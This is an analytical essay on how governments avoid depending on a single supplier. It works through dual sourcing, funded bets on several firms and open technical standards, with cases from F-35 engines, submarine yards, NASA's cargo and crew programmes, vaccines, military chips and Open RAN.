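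The feared long grounding has not happened so far. In July 2014 the Pentagon grounded all its F-35s, then only about 100 aircraft, for about two weeks after an engine fire. An engine vibration that cracked a fuel tube later stopped deliveries of new aircraft for two months, according to AVweb's *GE, Pratt & Whitney Battle Over F-35 Engine Upgrade*. These episodes cost little compared with a second engine, but a grounding now would affect a much larger fleet.

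The government had another chance to add a second supplier when it paid General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to develop "adaptive" engines, which can change how air flows through them to give more thrust or use less fuel. General Electric proposed putting its version in the F-35 for about $6 billion, while Pratt & Whitney offered to upgrade the F135 for $2.5 billion. The Pentagon chose the upgrade and ended the adaptive programme in its 2024 budget. *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* reports that officials considered the benefit of restoring competition but gave more weight to cost and to having one engine for all three versions of the aircraft. The F-35B, which lands vertically, needs extra connections that drive a lift fan, and foreign partners shared the cost of the existing support system.

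General Electric could still supply the engine for the next fighter. In January 2025 the Air Force raised the limit on its next-generation engine contracts with General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to $3.5 billion each. It is therefore still paying for two design teams, although it buys the F-35's engine only from Pratt & Whitney.

### The two submarine yards

Two American shipyards build nuclear submarines: Electric Boat, in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and Newport News Shipbuilding, in Virginia. In the early 1980s both were building the Los Angeles class. GAO's list of dual-sourced items included only two complete weapons, this submarine and a frigate. After the Cold War ended, the Navy cut its planned purchase of the next class, the Seawolf, from 29 submarines to three.

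The Navy was ordering so few submarines that closing one yard's submarine business would have been the cheapest option. In 1993 the Pentagon decided to keep both yards open by giving Electric Boat the third Seawolf submarine and Newport News an aircraft carrier. The Navy planned to buy its next class of submarines, the Virginia, only from Electric Boat. Congress objected and ordered the Navy to split the first boats between the yards and then hold a competition.

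The yards proposed a different arrangement, which Congress approved in 1997. Each yard specialises in certain sections of every submarine. Electric Boat builds the engine room and control room, for example, and Newport News builds the bow and stern. They take turns building the reactor section and assembling the finished boat, and they share the profit about equally. Neither yard has to learn how to build every section, so the Navy avoids much of the cost of dividing production.

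But Newport News and Electric Boat no longer compete, and each depends on the other. If a fire closed Newport News, Electric Boat would soon run out of bows and sterns, and would need years to learn to make them. Keeping skills and equipment at two sites would help the Navy rebuild after a disaster, but a serious stoppage at either one delays every submarine. The Navy might have been safer from such delays with one complete yard, though a disaster there could have destroyed the whole industry.

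The government has at least kept the yards under separate owners. When General Dynamics, which owns Electric Boat, tried to buy Newport News in 2001, the Justice Department sued to stop it. Northrop Grumman bought the yard instead, and in 2011 spun it off as part of an independent company, Huntington Ingalls.

The Navy has ordered about two Virginia-class submarines a year since 2011, but between 2022 and 2025 the yards completed only about 1.1–1.2 a year. They were short of skilled workers and parts, and were also starting on the larger Columbia class of missile submarines, the first of which is at least a year late. The Navy says the yards must reach 2.33 attack submarines a year to replace its older boats and those it has promised to sell to Australia. Keeping two yards in the 1990s gave the country more space and equipment for expansion, but a second yard could not make up for years of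 buying too few submarines to keep a large workforce and supply chain.

### The Pentagon's two-source rule

The Pentagon largely abandoned dual sourcing when budgets fell in the 1990s. In 1994, for example, the Navy chose one of its two Tomahawk producers to make all later missiles. The "two-to-production" standard of November 2025 revives the practice as a general rule for critical parts, though each military service's acquisition head can waive it, according to *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026).

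New scorecards will judge officials mainly on how quickly a weapon reaches the troops, and only secondarily on how many components and production lines have two sources. Testing a second firm's product takes time, so an official who wants a good score may prefer to ask for a waiver, or to find second sources for simple parts where competition matters least.

The Pentagon also wants to loosen its checks on contractors' costs. The Arms Control Association notes that, under the Pentagon's strategy, competition is supposed to control cost and quality without intrusive accounting. In particular, the Pentagon promises to cut back rules based on the Truth in Negotiations Act, which can oblige a company such as TransDigm to reveal its costs. This could work while two firms are bidding for the same orders. But if the Pentagon drops one after initial production, it may be left with a sole supplier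 and less information about production costs.

The memo gave officials 180 days, until early May 2026, to issue detailed guidance, according to Inside Government Contracts. In April Jerry McGinn, a former Pentagon acquisition official who supports the policy, wrote in Breaking Defense that the policy had attracted little attention and that the way forward was still unclear. He thought the best example of the approach was the Air Force's programme for drones that fly alongside piloted fighters. Three companies were building prototypes for the first batch, and as many as 20 hoped to compete for the second. The Air Force had planned that competition before the memo, so it is evidence that the approach is practical, but not that the policy has changed anything.

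McGinn also pointed to solid rocket motors, where government investment had attracted several new firms. But the rise in demand had worsened shortages of some parts further down the supply chain. Adding another motor manufacturer would not solve those shortages.

### When dual sourcing has paid

The engine war succeeded under conditions that are hard to reproduce. Developing the F110 cost more than $376 million, or about $190,000 for each of the 2,000 engines the Air Force expected to buy. Developing the F136 would have cost $4.4–5.4 billion in all, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 2,400 F-35s the United States planned to buy. Inflation explains only part of that difference. General Electric could adapt an existing bomber engine to make the F110, but it had to develop the F136 for a demanding new aircraft that could land vertically.

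Pratt & Whitney had also performed badly as the Air Force's supplier, and competition gave it a reason to fix known faults. Pilots and mechanics could see the improvement. By most accounts, the F135 was doing well when Congress was debating the F136, so a rival had less to improve. Lyon's finding that second producers tend to be brought in after quality problems suggests that the Pentagon has often used dual sourcing to improve the quality of missiles too.

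A large order also leaves room for the two firms' shares to change. The Air Force bought more than 300 fighter engines a year at the height of its contest, and Pratt & Whitney's share could rise from 25% to 64%. The Navy buys about two attack submarines a year, so a similar change would leave one yard with almost no work. Both engine companies also sold to foreign air forces and airlines, which made them less likely to leave the business after a bad year.

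Finally, the producers should compete on whatever the buyer will spend most on. Operation and support account for 65–70% of the lifetime cost of major weapons, according to Gansler and colleagues. General Electric's better warranty therefore mattered in 1984, and official analysts doubted that a second F-35 engine could recover its cost through savings on the purchase price alone. For simple missiles that need little maintenance, competing on price may be enough.

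## Funded bets: paying unproven firms to become alternatives

Dual sourcing needs two firms that can make a product, or can learn to. If there are fewer than two, a government may have to pay to create a supplier. This funding is a bet because the government may end up with nothing it can use. The F110 fighter engine was a fairly safe bet, because General Electric had made engines for decades and was adapting one that already worked. A company that has never reached orbit or sold a vaccine is much more likely to fail, so governments often fund several at once.

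### How many firms to fund

If each of n firms has a chance p of succeeding, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here 1 − p is one firm's chance of failing, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that they all fail. If each firm has a 30% chance of succeeding, the government has a 51% chance of at least one success with two firms and a 66% chance with three.

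Firms working on the same problem often fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a difficulty that would defeat every firm, such as a shared scientific assumption proving wrong, and each firm has a 50% chance of success otherwise. Each firm then has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 60%, however many the government funds.

| Firms funded | At least one success, independent failures | At least one success, with the shared risk |
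|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

Each extra firm also raises the chance of success by less than the one before. If a working supplier is worth $2 billion to the government and each bet costs $250 million, another firm is worth funding only if it raises that chance by at least 12.5 percentage points. By that standard, the government should fund three firms if their failures are independent, but only two if they share a risk of failure. Adding a firm with a different technology would often be better than adding another with the same one.

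The US Air Force spread its risk this way in the 1950s by running two programmes for intercontinental missiles and one for a shorter-range missile, with separate contractors for each part of the rocket (O'Connor and Curlee, 2025, *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*). Many of these companies later built the first American space rockets.

The number of firms a government funds should also depend on how many successes it needs. A government that already has one supplier needs only one success to have a second, but a government with none needs two, which is much harder to achieve. If five firms each have an independent 30% chance of success, at least two will succeed only 47% of the time.

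### What the government pays for

A government can reimburse a firm's costs as they arise, pay fixed sums when the firm completes agreed milestones, or pay only when the firm delivers the finished product. Reimbursing costs makes sense when nobody can predict what the work will cost, but the government bears the loss if the work goes badly. Milestones limit that loss because a firm that stalls receives no more money. Paying on delivery limits it further, but the firm must find the money for development elsewhere.

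Many programmes require a firm to spend its own money, which gives it a reason to abandon hopeless work and look for other customers. The requirement also favours firms that are good at raising money, which may not have the best engineers, and a financial crisis can leave all the firms without investors at once.

Finally, the government must decide whether to promise a purchase. Without a promise, a firm may develop a working product that nobody will buy. A promise removes that risk, but the product may still fail, and a government that orders too early may pay for something that never arrives.

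### NASA's cargo programme

With the Space Shuttle due to retire, NASA needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In August 2006 it picked SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler from six finalists, as Bergin (2006) reported in *NASA/COTS contracts*. Neither company had put anything into orbit. NASA offered SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013). It would pay a fixed amount for each milestone, from design reviews to a demonstration flight.

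Rocketplane Kistler missed several financial and technical milestones, and NASA ended the agreement in October 2007. Because NASA paid by milestone, it had spent only $32.1 million, less than a sixth of what it had offered, and had enough left to try another company. It reopened bidding for the remaining $174.7 million within days, Satellite Today (2007) reported. Orbital Sciences, which had not been among the 2006 finalists, won an agreement worth up to $170 million in February 2008.

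SpaceX and Orbital agreed to demonstrate a delivery within three years, although NASA officials told the auditors that such work usually took five or six. SpaceX ran nearly three years late and Orbital more than two. In the 2011 financial year NASA added milestones worth $118 million to each agreement. Even so, the companies paid more than half of the development costs, and NASA's share came to $743 million between 2006 and 2012.

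In December 2008 NASA also ordered 12 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion, before either company had flown its cargo spacecraft. This gave both firms a customer but weakened the protection that milestones had provided. By 2013 Orbital was on course to receive up to 70% of the money for six of its flights before it had completed a demonstration. The auditors thought NASA had paid about $150 million of this too soon. NASA replied that the station faced a greater risk if Orbital waited to start building the hardware.

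SpaceX's Dragon began regular deliveries in October 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in January 2014, according to SpaceRef. NASA soon needed both. After one of Orbital's rockets exploded in October 2014, Dragon made deliveries while Orbital's rocket was out of service. When a SpaceX rocket broke up in June 2015 with a Dragon on board, Cygnus flew on a United Launch Alliance rocket while SpaceX's rocket was out of service.

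The two spacecraft are no longer so independent. Orbital's rocket used Russian engines and a first stage built in Ukraine. Northrop Grumman, Orbital's successor, lost access to both after Russia's invasion in 2022 and is developing a new rocket. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* points out that, for now, Cygnus and Dragon both fly on SpaceX's Falcon 9. A fault in that rocket could stop both of NASA's cargo suppliers.

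### Commercial Crew

NASA took a similar approach to carrying astronauts. It narrowed the field from five funded companies in 2010 to four in 2011 and three in 2012. In 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing, for a capsule called Starliner, and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, for a crewed version of Dragon. It wanted two different spacecraft so that one would be available if the other was late or grounded, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

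SpaceX and Boeing were both supposed to be ready to carry astronauts by 2017. SpaceX first did so in 2020 and had completed 12 regular crew flights for NASA by June 2026, while Boeing had completed none.

In December 2019, a timing error made Starliner waste much of its fuel on its first test flight, which carried no crew, and the capsule never reached the station. In August 2021, before the second attempt, 13 of 24 valves in the propulsion system stuck shut, which delayed the flight until May 2022. Three thrusters failed during that flight. Investigators later found that NASA and Boeing had often fixed the immediate fault without finding its underlying cause, or had accepted it as unexplained (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

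In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station. Several thrusters failed on approach, and the crew lost full control of the spacecraft. They regained it and docked, but NASA decided not to risk bringing them home in Starliner. They returned on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025, about nine months after launch. Having a second supplier gave NASA a way to bring them back without relying on Russia.

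In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, released an investigation which found that the wish to keep two crew spacecraft had influenced discussions of risk, sometimes at the expense of safety. Witnesses described a widespread belief that the programme's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched". A buyer that badly wants a second supplier has a reason to overlook that supplier's faults, and a weak second supplier can then be more dangerous than none. This is a serious objection to funded bets where lives are at stake, but the buyer could meet it by giving the decision to fly to people who have no responsibility for keeping the supplier in business.

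The fixed-price contract also contributed to the problem, because under it NASA supervised Boeing less closely than it would have supervised a traditional contractor. Isaacman said this left the agency without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to certify it with confidence. NASA also did not use its limited right to see Boeing's flight simulator data, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

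In return, Boeing bore most of the extra cost, which had passed $2 billion by 2025. The failed test flight still cost NASA about $200 million, and the agency's auditors have questioned several payments to Boeing, including $127.9 million for later flights that may never take place.

### Did the cheaper bid save the programme?

SpaceX's contract was worth $1.6 billion less than Boeing's, but in 2014 the low price was not good evidence that SpaceX would succeed. NASA's auditors found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience in spaceflight and was using parts that had flown before. If NASA could have afforded only one contract and had put safety first, it might well have chosen Boeing. Without SpaceX's Dragon capsule, NASA would probably still be buying seats on Russia's Soyuz.

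Funding a second firm helps most when the buyer has overestimated the first. Suppose officials had given Boeing a 90% chance of success and SpaceX 60%. Adding SpaceX would have seemed to cut the risk of having no spacecraft from 10% to 4%, a small gain for $2.6 billion. But if Boeing's chance was really 50%, adding SpaceX cut that risk from 50% to 20%. Since officials cannot know how wrong they are, they should probably fund more firms than their forecasts alone would justify.

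Whether to keep funding Starliner is a harder question. In September 2026 NASA said it would spend another $359 million to improve the capsule and certify a new rocket for it (Fortune, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule*, 2026). It also plans to order a fifth and sixth flight (Xinhua, *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner*, 2026). The next flight, due in January 2027, will carry only cargo (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026). Astronauts are not due to fly on Starliner until 2028, and NASA plans to bring the International Space Station down by 2031.

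SpaceX plans to retire Dragon and Falcon 9 within a few years in favour of Starship, which is too large to dock with the station. Starliner may therefore be worth having even for three years of service or less, which would be a poor return if NASA could rely on Dragon throughout. Starliner could also be useful well after 2031 if the private stations that several American companies are developing open, because they will need a way to carry people.

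The plan could also leave NASA with a working capsule and no rocket ready to launch it. Starliner has flown on the Atlas V, which is being retired, and Vulcan, the new rocket NASA intends to certify, failed in November 2026.

### The anthrax vaccine

The United States had only one licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, made by Emergent BioSolutions. It required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out to develop a vaccine that would need no more than three doses. It hired two companies, VaxGen and Avecia, and reimbursed their costs. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) describes this as a sensible approach, because vaccines often fail during development.

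In November 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to buy 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $877.5 million, with the first 25 million due within two years. VaxGen was still at least a year from finishing the second of the three usual stages of human trials. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO report on anthrax vaccine production does not instill confidence* notes that the company had never developed and marketed a drug or vaccine.

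One official at the department had put the chance of success at 80–90%, while a senior figure at VaxGen put it at 10–15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage would normally have about a 30% chance and need another five to eight years. VaxGen signed anyway, because it expected the department to be flexible about the deadline. The department had no objective way to measure the vaccine's progress, so it had little means of checking its own optimism.

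The department would pay nothing until VaxGen delivered vaccine that met its requirements. This protected taxpayers, but VaxGen had few other sources of money and never employed more than 120 people on the work. NIH was still funding some development, but it cancelled later parts to pay for earlier parts that VaxGen was struggling to finish. Regulators had also not yet settled what evidence they would need before allowing an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency, so VaxGen was working toward requirements that could still change.

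The department extended the deadline by two years in May 2006. That November, regulators blocked VaxGen's next trial because the company had not shown that the vaccine would remain stable, and in December the department cancelled the contract. The department lost little money on the purchase, but five years after the attacks it still had no new vaccine.

A milestone contract would have suited a small company better. Congress changed the law in the same month to allow milestone payments of up to half a contract's value before delivery. The promise of large orders had also failed to attract the big drug companies, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. They had the money to develop a vaccine without help, but they had more profitable products to sell.

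Meanwhile, the department had acquired 10 million doses of Emergent's BioThrax as a stopgap by 2006, and it then bought 10 million more. VaxGen said these purchases raised the standard its own vaccine had to meet. A government needs a stockpile while it waits for a new supplier, but every order for the existing product makes the new one less urgent.

In 2008 Emergent bought VaxGen's unfinished vaccine. Emergent's own newer vaccine, which needs two doses after exposure to anthrax, won approval in 2023, giving the government a better product but from the same supplier.

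### Operation Warp Speed

The American government had far more money to spend and a more urgent need when it launched Operation Warp Speed, its programme for Covid-19 vaccines, in 2020. The programme backed six main vaccines, with two companies using each of three technologies. Regulators authorised two in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in July 2022. The other two never won authorisation in the United States.

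The right form of payment depended on what the company could afford. Pfizer took no US government money to develop its Covid-19 vaccine. It accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable on delivery once regulators had authorised the vaccine. These terms resembled VaxGen's, but Pfizer was rich enough to pay for its own trials and factories. Moderna was much smaller, so the government paid for much of its vaccine's development as well as ordering doses.

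Using three technologies reduced but did not eliminate the risk that all six vaccines would fail together. All six trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. Two of them, from Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, also relied on the same factory in Baltimore, owned by Emergent. In early 2021 workers there contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from the AstraZeneca one, ruining about 15 million doses' worth.

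Few programmes could justify spending on this scale. The pandemic was costing the country so much each month that getting one vaccine sooner was worth paying for several failures. A second anthrax vaccine would have been worth much less unless another attack came. The department therefore had reason to place fewer and smaller bets, but it did not have to stake its first large order on a single company.

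### Can governments pick winners?

Critics of this kind of spending often argue that governments are bad at choosing which companies will succeed, because officials know less than private investors, do not risk their own money, and may favour companies with political connections. The VaxGen and Starliner cases support part of this argument, since officials badly overrated the chances of both.

The case for funding several firms is stronger when officials are less certain which will succeed, because the government does not need to know in advance. NASA was wrong about Rocketplane Kistler and too confident in Boeing, but it still got cargo and crew spacecraft.

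Governments must still choose which firms to include, and they can leave out good ones. NASA funded Orbital only because it reopened the competition after Rocketplane Kistler failed. The first choice matters less if governments hold further rounds as firms fail or new ones appear.

Officials must also be willing to stop funding a firm that is failing. NASA dropped Rocketplane Kistler after about a year, when it had spent little and other companies were ready to bid. But it has supported Boeing's Starliner for more than a decade. By the time the capsule's problems were clear, replacing Boeing would have taken years of new development, and dropping it would have left SpaceX as the only American supplier. A programme with only two firms has this weakness whenever the government wants both to succeed. Funding more firms cheaply at the start, as NASA did between 2010 and 2012, helps only if one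 of the losers can still take over later.

### When a bet succeeds too well

A firm funded as an alternative can become dominant itself. NASA set out to avoid relying on one company, but its money helped build SpaceX into a company it now relies on. SpaceX dominates American launch, and since 2020 it has been the only American company to fly NASA's regular crew missions to the International Space Station.

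The government was still better off than before. In *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) used data on launches and government prices to model what would have happened without SpaceX. They found that SpaceX's competition with United Launch Alliance brought the government large gains. In their model, it also doubled the chance that United Launch Alliance would want to develop a cheaper rocket. These are estimates based on a hypothetical comparison, but United Launch Alliance did commit to building Vulcan after Falcon 9 had flown successfully.

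To preserve those gains, a government may have to keep funding newcomers after its first bet succeeds, as the Air Force did with its rocket development awards in 2018. NASA tried this with cargo in 2016, when it gave a third company, now called Sierra Space, a share of contracts worth up to $14 billion in total, alongside SpaceX and Orbital's successor. Sierra Space's Dream Chaser, a small spaceplane, could bring cargo back to Earth, which only SpaceX's Dragon can do at present. Ten years after the award, the spaceplane has yet to fly, and NASA's auditors say the date of its first flight is uncertain.

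## Licences, technical data and open interfaces

A government has to choose which firms to support when it splits an order or funds a newcomer. It can instead make changing supplier cheaper and leave open who the next supplier will be.

Suppose an army buys all its water pumps from one company. A licence would give another firm legal permission to build the same pump. Rights to the technical data would let the army share the drawings with another firm or use them for its own repairs. A standard interface, such as a fixed size of pipe fitting, would let the army replace the pump with a different design. A licence is little use without the drawings, and an army may own drawings it has no right to share. A standard interface avoids both problems because a rival firm can design its own pump.

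### Marconi and the Berlin conferences

Guglielmo Marconi's company dominated radio at sea in the early 1900s. It usually rented its equipment to shipowners together with an operator. Its stations refused ordinary messages from ships that used another company's system, so a shipowner who bought a German set could not use many shore stations for routine communication.

Germany called a conference in Berlin in August 1903 to stop shore stations from refusing contact with ships that used rival wireless systems. The German delegate, Sydow, said that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had agreed to use only Marconi equipment in its shore stations and to refuse contact with ships that used other systems. Lloyd's stations had already ignored calls from such ships, according to the minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903). Germany proposed that every shore station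 serving ships should accept messages from any system, at reasonable charges, and that governments should license only stations that complied. Stations used only for warships would be exempt. Germany also had a commercial interest, since two of its largest electrical companies had just formed Telefunken, a rival to Marconi.

Britain and Italy led the opposition, according to a library note by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The British delegate, J. C. Lamb, said the technology was still developing and the Post Office had no power over messages to ships outside British waters. He added that Parliament would have to pass a new law and would be reluctant to harm people who had legally built a working service. The French delegate, Bordelongue, replied that the longer governments waited, the more such people they would harm. His argument applies to many later monopolies,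 because opening an interface is easiest before a company has built its business on a closed one.

In 1906, 29 states met in Berlin again and signed a convention that required ships and shore stations to exchange messages, according to ITU's *History*. An additional agreement extended the duty to messages between ships, according to ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)*. Britain did not sign it, and a general rule for ships followed only in 1912, after the Titanic sank.

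Marconi remained the leading company at sea, but shipowners could now buy another system without losing contact with the shore. The rule could work quickly because Marconi's rivals already had working equipment and needed access to his stations more than money or help with their designs.

### Second sources for military chips

In the 1950s and 1960s, the American military went further and required each of its chip suppliers to find another American firm that could make an identical chip, according to Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011). Without a second source, a missile designed around one company's chip would be late if that company had production problems or left the business. To meet the requirement, firms exchanged designs and taught each other enough about their manufacturing processes to make the chips match.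 The research group Employ America describes the contracts as linking procurement to technology transfer.

Mowery credits the policy with helping new firms enter and spreading knowledge among them. More firms tried more technical approaches, and strong competition then removed the weaker ones. But he describes several policies working together, and the history does not show how much the second-source rule achieved by itself.

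The US government's 1956 antitrust settlement with AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, led to a form of compulsory licensing. AT&T had invented the transistor in 1947 and held the most important patents. It was already sharing the technology in 1952, when companies that had paid a $25,000 licence fee could attend a course on making transistors. After the settlement, it licensed its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates and asked for access to the other firms' patents in return.

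The American military was also willing to buy from firms that had never supplied it, whereas European defence ministries mostly used established companies. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal research contracts in the American semiconductor industry but made 63% of its sales.

Sales of integrated circuits in the United States grew from $4 million in 1962 to more than $2 billion in 1978, so a second producer could gain experience quickly without taking much work from the first. Few weapons have a market that grows this fast. Without such growth, sharing chip production would probably have been expensive, because early chips had a steep learning curve, with costs falling by 20–30% at each doubling of output.

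The same growth weakened the government's influence. The government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962 but only 10% of those sold in 1978. In 1980 the Pentagon began a six-year programme, with a budget of slightly more than $200 million, to develop fast chips for military use. It took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. By then chipmakers had better customers than the Pentagon, which faced the same problem again when it depended on IBM for secure chips.

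### Why a monopolist might invite a rival

A company may want a second supplier for its own product. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) studied a monopolist whose customers must spend money before they can use its product. Customers may refuse to buy because they expect the monopolist to exploit them once they have spent that money, a problem known as hold-up.

Suppose a computer maker needs a million chips, each worth $100 to it, and must spend $30 million designing its computer around them. At $60 a chip, it would gain $10 million. But once the computer maker has paid for the design, the chipmaker could charge nearly $100 a chip, and the computer maker would lose almost $30 million. It therefore refuses to use the chip. If the chipmaker first licenses a rival, and competition keeps the price near $60, the computer maker can safely go ahead. If each chip costs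 $40 to make, the chipmaker would earn $10 million from half the orders, plus any royalties, instead of nothing.

Farrell and Gallini found that a monopolist can gain by committing to a second source when the customer's initial costs are large. If those costs are small, the monopolist can usually earn just as much without the commitment. A government about to build an aircraft around one engine has very large initial costs, so it has a good chance of persuading the supplier to accept a second source, but only if it asks before choosing the engine.

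Intel wanted its 8086 processor to become the industry standard and needed a second producer, so it approached Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), according to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994). AMD gave up a partnership with another chipmaker, and in 1982 it signed a ten-year agreement with Intel under which each company could earn the right to make the other's products.

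In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only producer of a later processor, the 80386. It kept the decision secret because it feared that the news could limit the chip's market, as Farrell and Gallini's theory would predict. AMD continued to believe for about two years that the agreement had a future. It then reverse-engineered the chip and released its own version in March 1991, nearly five years after Intel's became available.

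An arbitrator found that Intel had acted in bad faith, though the contract had not obliged it to hand over the 80386. He gave AMD a free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's version of the chip, and the court upheld the award in 1994. By the time AMD got the licence, Intel had gone years without a direct competitor. A government that relies on a supplier to bring in a rival as a second source should therefore make sure that their contract covers later versions of the product.

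### Who can repair the F-35

When the Pentagon buys a weapon, it negotiates separately for information about how the weapon works and for the right to use that information. The government generally has unlimited rights to the data on a part if it paid for all of the part's development, and its rights are narrower if the company paid. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the law gives the government unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, regardless of who paid.

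However, the law excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data" from this last right, and a repair may depend on such data. For example, a mechanic might be entitled to instructions for removing a damaged panel but not to details of how the manufacturer shaped and coated it. Officials and contractors often disagree about where maintenance ends and manufacturing begins.

Military mechanics cannot repair some corrosion on the F-35 fighter without a contractor's help, because they lack the technical data. There are too few contractor staff to respond quickly. The programme office receives some data, but its copies are often out of date, so it pays for access to the contractor's computer systems.

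GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon work out which F-35 data it needed and what the data would cost. The programme released an intellectual property strategy only in July 2025. Officials also sought better terms on data when negotiating the contract for the 15th to 17th batches of aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program and Lockheed Martin Look for Way Forward on Data Rights*. They saw a possible five-year maintenance contract as further leverage, Defense Daily reported in *Expansion of Government Data Rights Possible in F-35 Performance-Based Logistics Contract*.

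These efforts have not settled the dispute. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found no clear timetable for solving the data problems, and a new $13.7 billion plan to improve the fleet's readiness does not address them. The share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. Spare parts were scarce, repairs were slow and new software was late, so better access to data would have prevented only part of the decline, and nobody has estimated how much.

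In September 2025 GAO asked Congress to clarify the treatment of manufacturing data that mechanics need for maintenance. The House and Senate had both included "right to repair" measures in their drafts of the annual defence act, but the final version, passed that December, left them out.

The Army had more success with a new gun system for its Stryker armoured vehicle. It gave higher marks to bidders that offered more data rights, so they had to offer data to win, and it obtained a complete set of technical data. It had failed to get unlimited rights for the Stryker itself, whose manufacturer already had the Army as a customer and so had less reason to offer them. In 2024 the Army had to give that manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition.

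### What companies object to

A company may have spent its own money on a manufacturing process that it also uses for other customers. If an engine maker gave the Pentagon full instructions for coating turbine blades, and the Pentagon passed them to a rival, the rival could also use them to compete for airline orders. The engine maker would want a price that covered the sales it might lose, and that price could be far more than the data is worth to the Pentagon. It may also fear that customers will blame it for another firm's bad repair.

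GAO notes that demanding all the technical data can raise the price of a weapon or discourage companies from bidding. When the Pentagon surveyed more than 200 programmes, nearly half of respondents said the price companies had asked for data or rights was not fair and reasonable. That is the buyers' opinion, but it suggests that many of them asked too late, when only one company could sell what they needed.

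A buyer may also struggle to use some of the data it receives. The Navy's F/A-18 fighter office checks a 5% sample of each data delivery and returns the whole delivery if it finds an error. It has rejected 80% of deliveries because the contractor had marked documents with improper restrictions.

The Navy's F/A-18 office found a compromise when it bought its last batch of aircraft. It obtained a full set of technical data and can share some of it freely. If work that requires other data involves a new part or one critical to safety, the manufacturer gets the first chance to do it. If the manufacturer refuses, the Navy can give the data to another firm. This protects the manufacturer's business but gives it less reason to delay or turn down repairs.

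Good technical data doesn't guarantee a second supplier, because another firm may never recover its set-up costs on a small order of spare parts. The data is more immediately useful to a government with its own repair workshops.

### Open RAN

A mobile phone network connects to phones through its radio access network, or RAN, which consists of antennas, radios and the computers that control them. Operators have usually bought a site's radios and computers from the same company because equipment from different companies did not work together. Open RAN is an attempt to standardise the connections between them, so that an operator could buy radios from one company and software from another. A group of large operators founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to write the specifications.

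Governments became interested in open interfaces when they excluded Huawei, the Chinese company that was the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment. In July 2020 Britain told its operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. This left them mainly with two suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Britain announced £250 million to bring in others, and later agreed with its operators to aim to carry 35% of mobile traffic over equipment with open interfaces by 2030. In 2022 the US Congress provided $1.5 billion for a fund to support open networks and new suppliers.

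Government funding for alternative suppliers has not changed the market much. In 2025 Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung, all major suppliers before the funding began, still accounted for more than 90% of global sales of radio access equipment.

A network can meet an open standard and still come almost entirely from one company. In December 2023 AT&T placed the largest American order for open equipment, agreeing to spend up to about $14 billion over five years with Ericsson. Ericsson was to replace Nokia's equipment in much of the network, so AT&T would go from depending on two suppliers to depending mostly on one. AT&T planned to carry 70% of its wireless traffic on equipment capable of using open interfaces by late 2026. Some smaller suppliers have a part in the project, and AT&T may find it easier to add other companies' radios later.

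New operators were more willing to combine suppliers. Rakuten opened a national network in Japan in 2020 with equipment and software from many companies, showing that the idea could work at scale. In the United States, Dish built an open network from scratch and received a $50 million federal grant for a testing centre. In 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and began to close the network. Dish had struggled to win enough customers, a problem that open interfaces could not solve. The closure meant that new equipment makers lost an important buyer.

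Combining products from several suppliers gives an operator more work. When calls fail, the radio maker may blame the software company, and the operator needs engineers who can find the fault. A large operator may prefer to pay one company to take responsibility for everything. Operators also cut their spending on radio networks sharply in 2023 and 2024, after building much of their 5G coverage, so newcomers competed for fewer orders.

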